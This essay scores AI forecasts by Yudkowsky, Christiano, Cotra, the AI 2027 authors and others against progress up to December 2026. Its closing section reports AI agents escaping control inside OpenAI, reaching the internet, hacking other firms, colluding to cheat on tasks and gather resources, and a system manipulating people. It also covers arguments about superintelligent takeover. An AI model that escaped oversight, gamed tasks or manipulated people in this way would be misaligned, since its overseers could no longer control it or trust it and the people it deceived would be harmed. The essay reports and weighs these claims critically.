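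An error about dates should therefore make readers doubt his other dates. It matters less for the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone whenever it arrived, because that claim contains no date. The errors in the 1999 and 2001 forecasts are also partly connected. Yudkowsky hurried to build AI because he expected nanotechnology by 2010, and the hurry may have influenced what he thought his team could do.

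Being wrong about how AI will develop can mean being wrong about how dangerous it is. In a 2016 exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky based his case on three claims: that an AI can have almost any goal, that it could harm people just because they are made of useful atoms, and that its abilities might grow very fast or end up far beyond ours. The speed matters because many companies improving their systems over several years could learn from smaller accidents, whereas nobody would have time to notice and fix a fault in a single AI that jumped ahead within a week. Garfinkel argued that a fast jump was a core premise of the early case for AI risk, so doubts about it should have lowered people's estimates of the risk. Habryka replied that the case works almost as well for a jump that takes a year. He granted that things would look very different if AI spent five years or more at around human level,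 but thought few people expected this.

Slower progress weakens the argument without refuting it. How much it weakens the argument depends on whether the problems that appear in weaker systems are the same ones that would make stronger systems deadly. The extra years are very valuable if they are, but much less so if the worst problems appear only when an AI is strong enough to win, as Yudkowsky expects.

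Events have not yet tested Yudkowsky's claims about danger. The kind of nanotechnology he feared never arrived, so his 1999 forecast was wrong about timing but gives no direct evidence about whether the technology would have led to war or extinction. Every extinction prediction made by someone now living has either failed or is still open, so a grader has to rely on the smaller claims that led to the prediction.

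### What a fair sample would contain

A month before Garfinkel's post, a LessWrong user called Jotto had complained that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for forecasts nobody could check. Yudkowsky had written about watching other people slowly reach conclusions he had reached six years earlier. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* sets four conditions for such a claim. The forecaster must publish the forecasts in advance, word them so that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or selection.

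Very few of Yudkowsky's statements meet all four conditions. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and has avoided turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities. But if his statements are too vague to count as successes, many are also too vague to count as failures. Jotto conceded that Garfinkel's list was not a forecasting record either.

A fair study could extract every claim about the future from Yudkowsky's early essays and plans, the debate with Hanson, the 2013 paper on self-improvement, and his posts and bets since AlphaGo. It would have to include the easy claims and the successes, such as his 2000 forecast that companies would pay for AI that helps programmers. Graders who don't know who made each claim would then decide whether it concerns a date, a mechanism or a danger, how confidently it is worded, and whether it came true. Claims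 that share an assumption would count as one.

The study would also need to examine other people's records in the same way. Habryka said he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. If he is right, Garfinkel's examples show how hard it is to forecast technology and give no reason to trust Yudkowsky less than his colleagues. The best comparison would be with people who answered the same questions in the same years, as Hanson, Moravec and Bostrom sometimes did.

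It does not take very many claims to tell a sound forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose again that predictions made with 90 percent confidence come true 90 percent of the time for the sound forecaster and 60 percent of the time for the overconfident one. With 20 independent predictions, a grader who requires at least 16 successes will wrongly fail the sound forecaster about 4 percent of the time and wrongly pass the overconfident one about 5 percent of the time. Yudkowsky has probably made more than 20 confident claims about AI that events have now settled, but Garfinkel considered only two of the ones in his post clear-cut, and Yudkowsky made both before he turned 23.

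## Forecasts made since 2021, compared with progress to December 2026

In November 2021 Yudkowsky again discussed whether change would be sudden or gradual, this time with Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through visible growth, with large revenue and investment well before any system could seize power. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary years and then a sharp break. Both based their short-term forecasts on existing trends, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on.

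### A gold medal that neither man expected

In one of the bets he offered, Christiano gave a 25 percent chance that automation would push economic growth above 10 percent for four consecutive years before 2045. But Yudkowsky thought the world would probably end before any such boom, so he couldn't collect if he was right. He also doubted that he could name any event in the following five years that he considered 75 percent likely and Christiano considered 25 percent likely.

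They did find a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and put the chance that an AI would be good enough for gold by the 2025 contest at under 8 percent. Yudkowsky spent less time on it and said more than 16 percent by the end of 2025, which he described as doubling a public forecast. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) treated the two figures as 8 percent and 16 percent.

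In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Readers of Christiano's post argued about whether this met the exact terms, which mentioned exam conditions, but the models clearly showed the ability Yudkowsky had meant.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the same event in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and experts gave it 8.6 percent.

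| Forecaster | Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |

Lower scores are better. To compare Yudkowsky with Christiano, divide the probabilities they gave to what happened:

Likelihood ratio = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

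A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight on questions of this type. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had published both figures in advance, as one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky or an eighth of a bit for himself. (One bit doubles the odds.)

Yudkowsky won, but he had also put the odds at about five to one against, so he was just less wrong than the others. Over many such questions, a forecaster who always says 16 percent gets a better Brier score than one who always says 8 percent if more than 12 percent of the events happen, but we can't tell from one gold medal how often they do.

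Some readers thought even doubling the odds was too much, because neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable. People with no reputation at stake did better than any of the experts. In a play-money prediction market that a reader set up for the bet, one trader pushed the price down from 58 to 40 percent and thought this was a good trade. A forecast of 40 percent would have scored 0.36.

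The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano had written in 2022 that an AI would get four attempts, and that most of his 8 percent came from the chance that one of the four contests would happen to be easy for machines. He gave under 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, and said that a gold medal without it would change his mind less. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem, so the models' failure on it doesn't count against his forecast.

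### Where Christiano did better

During the exchange, Christiano listed subjects on which he expected Yudkowsky to forecast badly. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. He also thought Yudkowsky was not confident enough that spending on AI would keep growing. He said it would be crazy for a company to spend a billion dollars on a technology and then suddenly earn a hundred billion a year from it.

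Events have mostly favoured Christiano on these points. AI companies reached revenues of that size, but after years of rapidly growing sales and investment. DeepMind did not pull far ahead of its competitors. One reader who later reviewed part of the exchange judged that Christiano looked "mildly better", because he had predicted larger revenue and investment before general AI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The same reader thought Christiano had been wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia and that Yudkowsky had done better on the Olympiad question. The comparison is uneven because Yudkowsky mostly declined to make confident predictions, so he had fewer chances to be wrong.

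Christiano also said in 2021 that Yudkowsky's dates for AI were generally too short. Around the time of the bet, he put the chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 at 25 percent, and wrote that an Olympiad gold might raise it to 40 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. He has therefore moved towards Yudkowsky on urgency, though gradual growth in revenue and ability still better describes the five years since their exchange.

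### Biological anchors

A few weeks after that exchange, Yudkowsky published the dialogue in which he discussed his own forecasts as a teenager. Its main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's method, known as "biological anchors", was a much more careful version of the one that Moravec and the young Yudkowsky had used:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
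2. Use this and other biological quantities, such as the total computing done by nervous systems during evolution, to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy.
3. Estimate how fast chips become cheaper, training budgets grow and algorithms become more efficient.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

Cotra's middle estimate was in the early 2050s. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs. He thought people had repeatedly used biology to get a respectable-looking date about thirty years away. He did not offer a date of his own that anyone could score.

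A 2026 retrospective attributed the late date mainly to Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She had relied on the only study of the subject at the time, whose figure turned out to be far too low, and had then rounded that figure down. Her other estimates were more or less right.

A simplified example shows how much one input can matter. Suppose a project needs a billion times more effective computing than today's, where effective computing is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The wait is

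Years = ln(1,000,000,000) / ln(yearly growth in effective computing)

If physical computing doubles and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year, effective computing grows 2.6-fold a year and the wait is about 22 years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, effective computing grows sixfold a year and the wait is under 12 years.

Yudkowsky was right to distrust Cotra's date, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But he objected to the whole method, and one wrong input doesn't show that the method was hopeless. With a better estimate of algorithmic progress, the same calculation would have given a much earlier date. This doesn't answer his objection that nobody could know beforehand which inputs were wrong.

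One reader of the 2026 review suspected that social pressure had also affected the result, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have changed another input to keep the answer looking reasonable. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date forward, and that she attributed most of them to further thought and conversation, not to events. The reviewer found the suspicion less convincing after looking into it, because Cotra had so few alternatives for the most important number. The original estimate of the early 2050s could still prove right, since nobody has yet built AI that transforms the economy.

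### How different groups did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

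Many of the numbers come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd joined it in August 2025. Two of its questions concern FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test that uses problems from programming contests. Another concerns the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR records how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

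| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
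| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

Revenue here means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It was the one subject on which Todd may have been too optimistic. He expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

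Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. If a score goes from 2 to 4 percent in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12 percent two years later, while doubling every six months gives 64 percent. Scores near the bottom of a hard test tend to rise more like the doubling forecast, and they slow down only as they approach 100.

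The misses in the first three rows of the table may reflect a single mistake, because a forecaster who expected the faster trend to end would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Todd was also grading his own forecasts, over a period when progress happened to be fast. The cautious groups would look better in a study that ended in a slow year.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where it is usually right to assume that things will stay much as they are. That habit helped them on GDP and employment, which almost everyone correctly expected to change little, but probably hurt them on AI's abilities. Company leaders had an advantage in forecasting those abilities because they could see unfinished models. But they also had a financial reason to predict success, and it is impossible to tell from a period of rapid progress whether they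 were well informed or merely optimistic.

### Solving open problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem was about 2054. The example was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

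In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that a smooth flow, under a smooth outside force, can break down in a finite time. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

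A median does not give the probability that the researchers would have put on 2026. But suppose one of them thought the problem equally likely to fall in any year, with even odds of a solution within 30 years. Then

Chance within 21 months = 1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 0.04

Her Brier score would be 0.92. Todd himself gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027, for a score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and unsolved ones. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the breakthrough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

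How much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. In *anaguma's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong, anaguma (2024) relays an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with help from AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex, and had published computer-checked proofs of related results. He worried that OpenAI might have trained its model on their sessions. If it did, the two mathematicians contributed more to the proof than the announcement suggested. The surveyed researchers' forecast would still have been about 28 years too late, because AI did much of the work either way.

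Yudkowsky made no known forecast for these problems. The speed of the change fits his view that experts often can't tell when a breakthrough is near. It also fits Christiano's view that ability rises along measurable trends, since FrontierMath scores had been climbing quickly for more than a year beforehand. Few people who saw this trend expected it to extend to unsolved problems.

### AI 2027 and its scorecard

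The best-known aggressive forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress until companies build superintelligence at the end of 2027, and it contains dozens of numbers. The group chose this scenario as roughly the most likely single path, but thought superintelligence was more likely to arrive later than earlier.

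In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. For each measure, they calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the scenario has a score rising by a certain amount in ten months and it takes 20, the pace is 50 percent. They found an overall pace of about 65 percent, so a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75 percent, which shortens that to 16 months.

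The results were uneven:

- They had predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, and it reached about $20 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, they predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5 percent.
- They had thought AI was already speeding up research more in early 2025 than they later believed, so this measure was behind too.

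The choice of method also changed the result. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the pace came out at 75 percent, with a median of 84 percent. The graph they had published for METR's time horizons contained an error. Real progress was at 104 percent of the pace they had intended to draw, but only 66 percent of the pace they drew. A critic could fairly hold them to the published line, because that was what readers saw.

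They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that coding agents would begin to work more like employees. Qualitative predictions are easier to satisfy than numerical ones, and the forecasters were grading their own.

The same group's dates for future milestones have moved back and forth. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. By then, Todd was citing the group's estimate that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's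 pace.

### A sudden change of forecast in November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's internal models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The contribution from AI alone is then

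Speed with AI's contribution = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to do all office work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration this large by November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

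So forecasters whom many readers considered reckless had predicted too much progress for most of 2025 and, on this measure, too little for 2026. Nikola Jurkovic drew a similar conclusion from METR's report. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, if nobody intervenes.

The METR estimate is a weak basis for such large changes. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and varying the assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would have added only 8 percent to the pace, even if the guess that it caused 80 percent of the acceleration was right. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence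 for this. If the acceleration is real, it will be the most important evidence so far on whether AI can speed up its own development, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 without such evidence.

### Missed dates and a confident sceptic

Company leaders have missed some dates by much more than Todd's rule of thumb would suggest. In May 2024, Elon Musk was asked how long it would take to reach AGI and answered, "Next year," but it did not arrive in 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) scores him zero out of ten, and reports that he then moved the date to 2026 and put a 10 percent chance on his company's Grok 5 being AGI. The second statement is better because it includes a probability, but 10 percent is hardly a prediction that AGI will arrive.

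The same scorecard gives four out of ten to a prediction that AI agents would "materially change" companies' output in 2025. The agents appeared, but Gartner, a research firm, found that 74 percent of companies still had trouble moving AI beyond trial projects. This is closer to the pattern Todd describes, in which the technology arrives roughly on time but is late to affect ordinary businesses.

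Sceptics have made confident errors too. Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI companies, said in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company", and that the large technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked this against their accounts:

| Company | Revenue growth in 2024 | Revenue growth in 2025 | Revenue growth in the first half of 2026 |
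|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Zitron set no date for Meta's death, so someone could say it hasn't happened yet. Luu responds by examining Zitron's reasoning. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, though Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Even if that were true, Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business, and companies whose sales rise by 15 to 30 percent a year are not desperate for growth.

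Luu is a useful grader because he has criticised the other side as well. In 2022 he checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found most of them wrong and badly reasoned. He also points out that a forecaster can have good reasons and a poor record, or the reverse, so counting hits and misses is not enough. Zitron was wrong about Meta, but he could still be right to doubt that AI companies will ever earn back what they have invested, since rapid sales growth doesn't prove that they will.

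### The 2025 book after one year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that companies train AI systems without choosing or understanding what those systems will end up pursuing. It concludes that a superintelligence would have aims its makers did not intend, that keeping people alive would not be the most efficient way to achieve those aims, and that the superintelligence could win any conflict with humanity. The book therefore calls for everyone to stop trying to build one.

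Published on the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews what had happened since. It begins with AI agents that could do hours of programming work, and with Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking ability it compares to a nation state's. It then describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. It says groups of these agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and that in a similar incident an Anthropic system manipulated people. It also says that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened, and that an outside investigation in August found it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

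These events support the book's claim that training can produce systems that do things their makers neither wanted nor foresaw. They also count against the view that companies would easily contain such systems. They are much weaker evidence for what the book says about superintelligence, because people found and stopped these agents. The review also describes the agents as debating one another, choosing leaders and investigating their own mortality. That may accurately describe the text they produced, but it does not establish what happened inside them.

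| Claim in the book | Evidence by December 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose | Agents cheated, escaped and sought resources | Supported for present systems, though critics dispute how to read the incidents |
| AI will be able to break out of its makers' control | Agents reached the internet and entered other companies' computers | Partly supported, since people regained control |
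| A superintelligence would defeat humanity | None directly | Cannot yet be scored |
| If anyone builds it, everyone dies | None directly | Cannot yet be scored |

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate work, read the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that it offers no real evidence for its central claim. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but their complaint does fit the last two rows of the table. "Unfalsifiable" goes too far, though. The claim in the book's title would be proved false if a company built a superintelligence and people were still alive decades later, although nobody can run that test safely.

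Asterisk's *More Was Possible* finds that roughly the first two-thirds of the book repeats a story that Yudkowsky and others told mostly between 2005 and 2008. Since then, AI safety has grown into a large field, and many of its researchers agree about the danger but not that extinction is nearly certain. The argument's age doesn't make it false, but they developed it before anyone had a language model to study, so they should say which parts they would change now that researchers can examine real systems.

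Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about technology, rejects the description of 2026 that the review relies on. In *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (2026), he calls that year the "year of rogue AI that wasn't" and is more concerned about companies and governments using AI to concentrate power. Both dangers could be real, and the security failures matter whether or not anyone calls the agents rogue.

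Shahin Kaveh, a physicist, challenges the step from superintelligence to extinction in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He is criticizing *AI 2027*, but his objection also applies to the book. He accepts that machines could become better than people at almost everything and have the wrong goals. He argues that people who predict extinction treat the world like a chessboard, on which the stronger player always finds a way to win. An AI that wanted to replace humanity would have to move enormous amounts of material and prepare attacks around the world without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky's comparison with chess has the same limit. But the objection gives more reason to doubt a quick takeover than a slow one, because an AI that people trusted could do much of the preparation openly, with their help.

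The authors and their critics have not agreed on what would change their minds. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong in June 2025, Valentine (2025) proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like the present. He suspected that general AI would still seem imminent then, as it had for years. He admitted that "basically like it does today" was hard to define, so people could easily dispute whether the condition had been met. When he wrote the post, AI had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem or broken into other companies' computers, so 2028 would have to look much calmer than late 2026 to meet his condition. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan has a firmer deadline of January 1, 2030.
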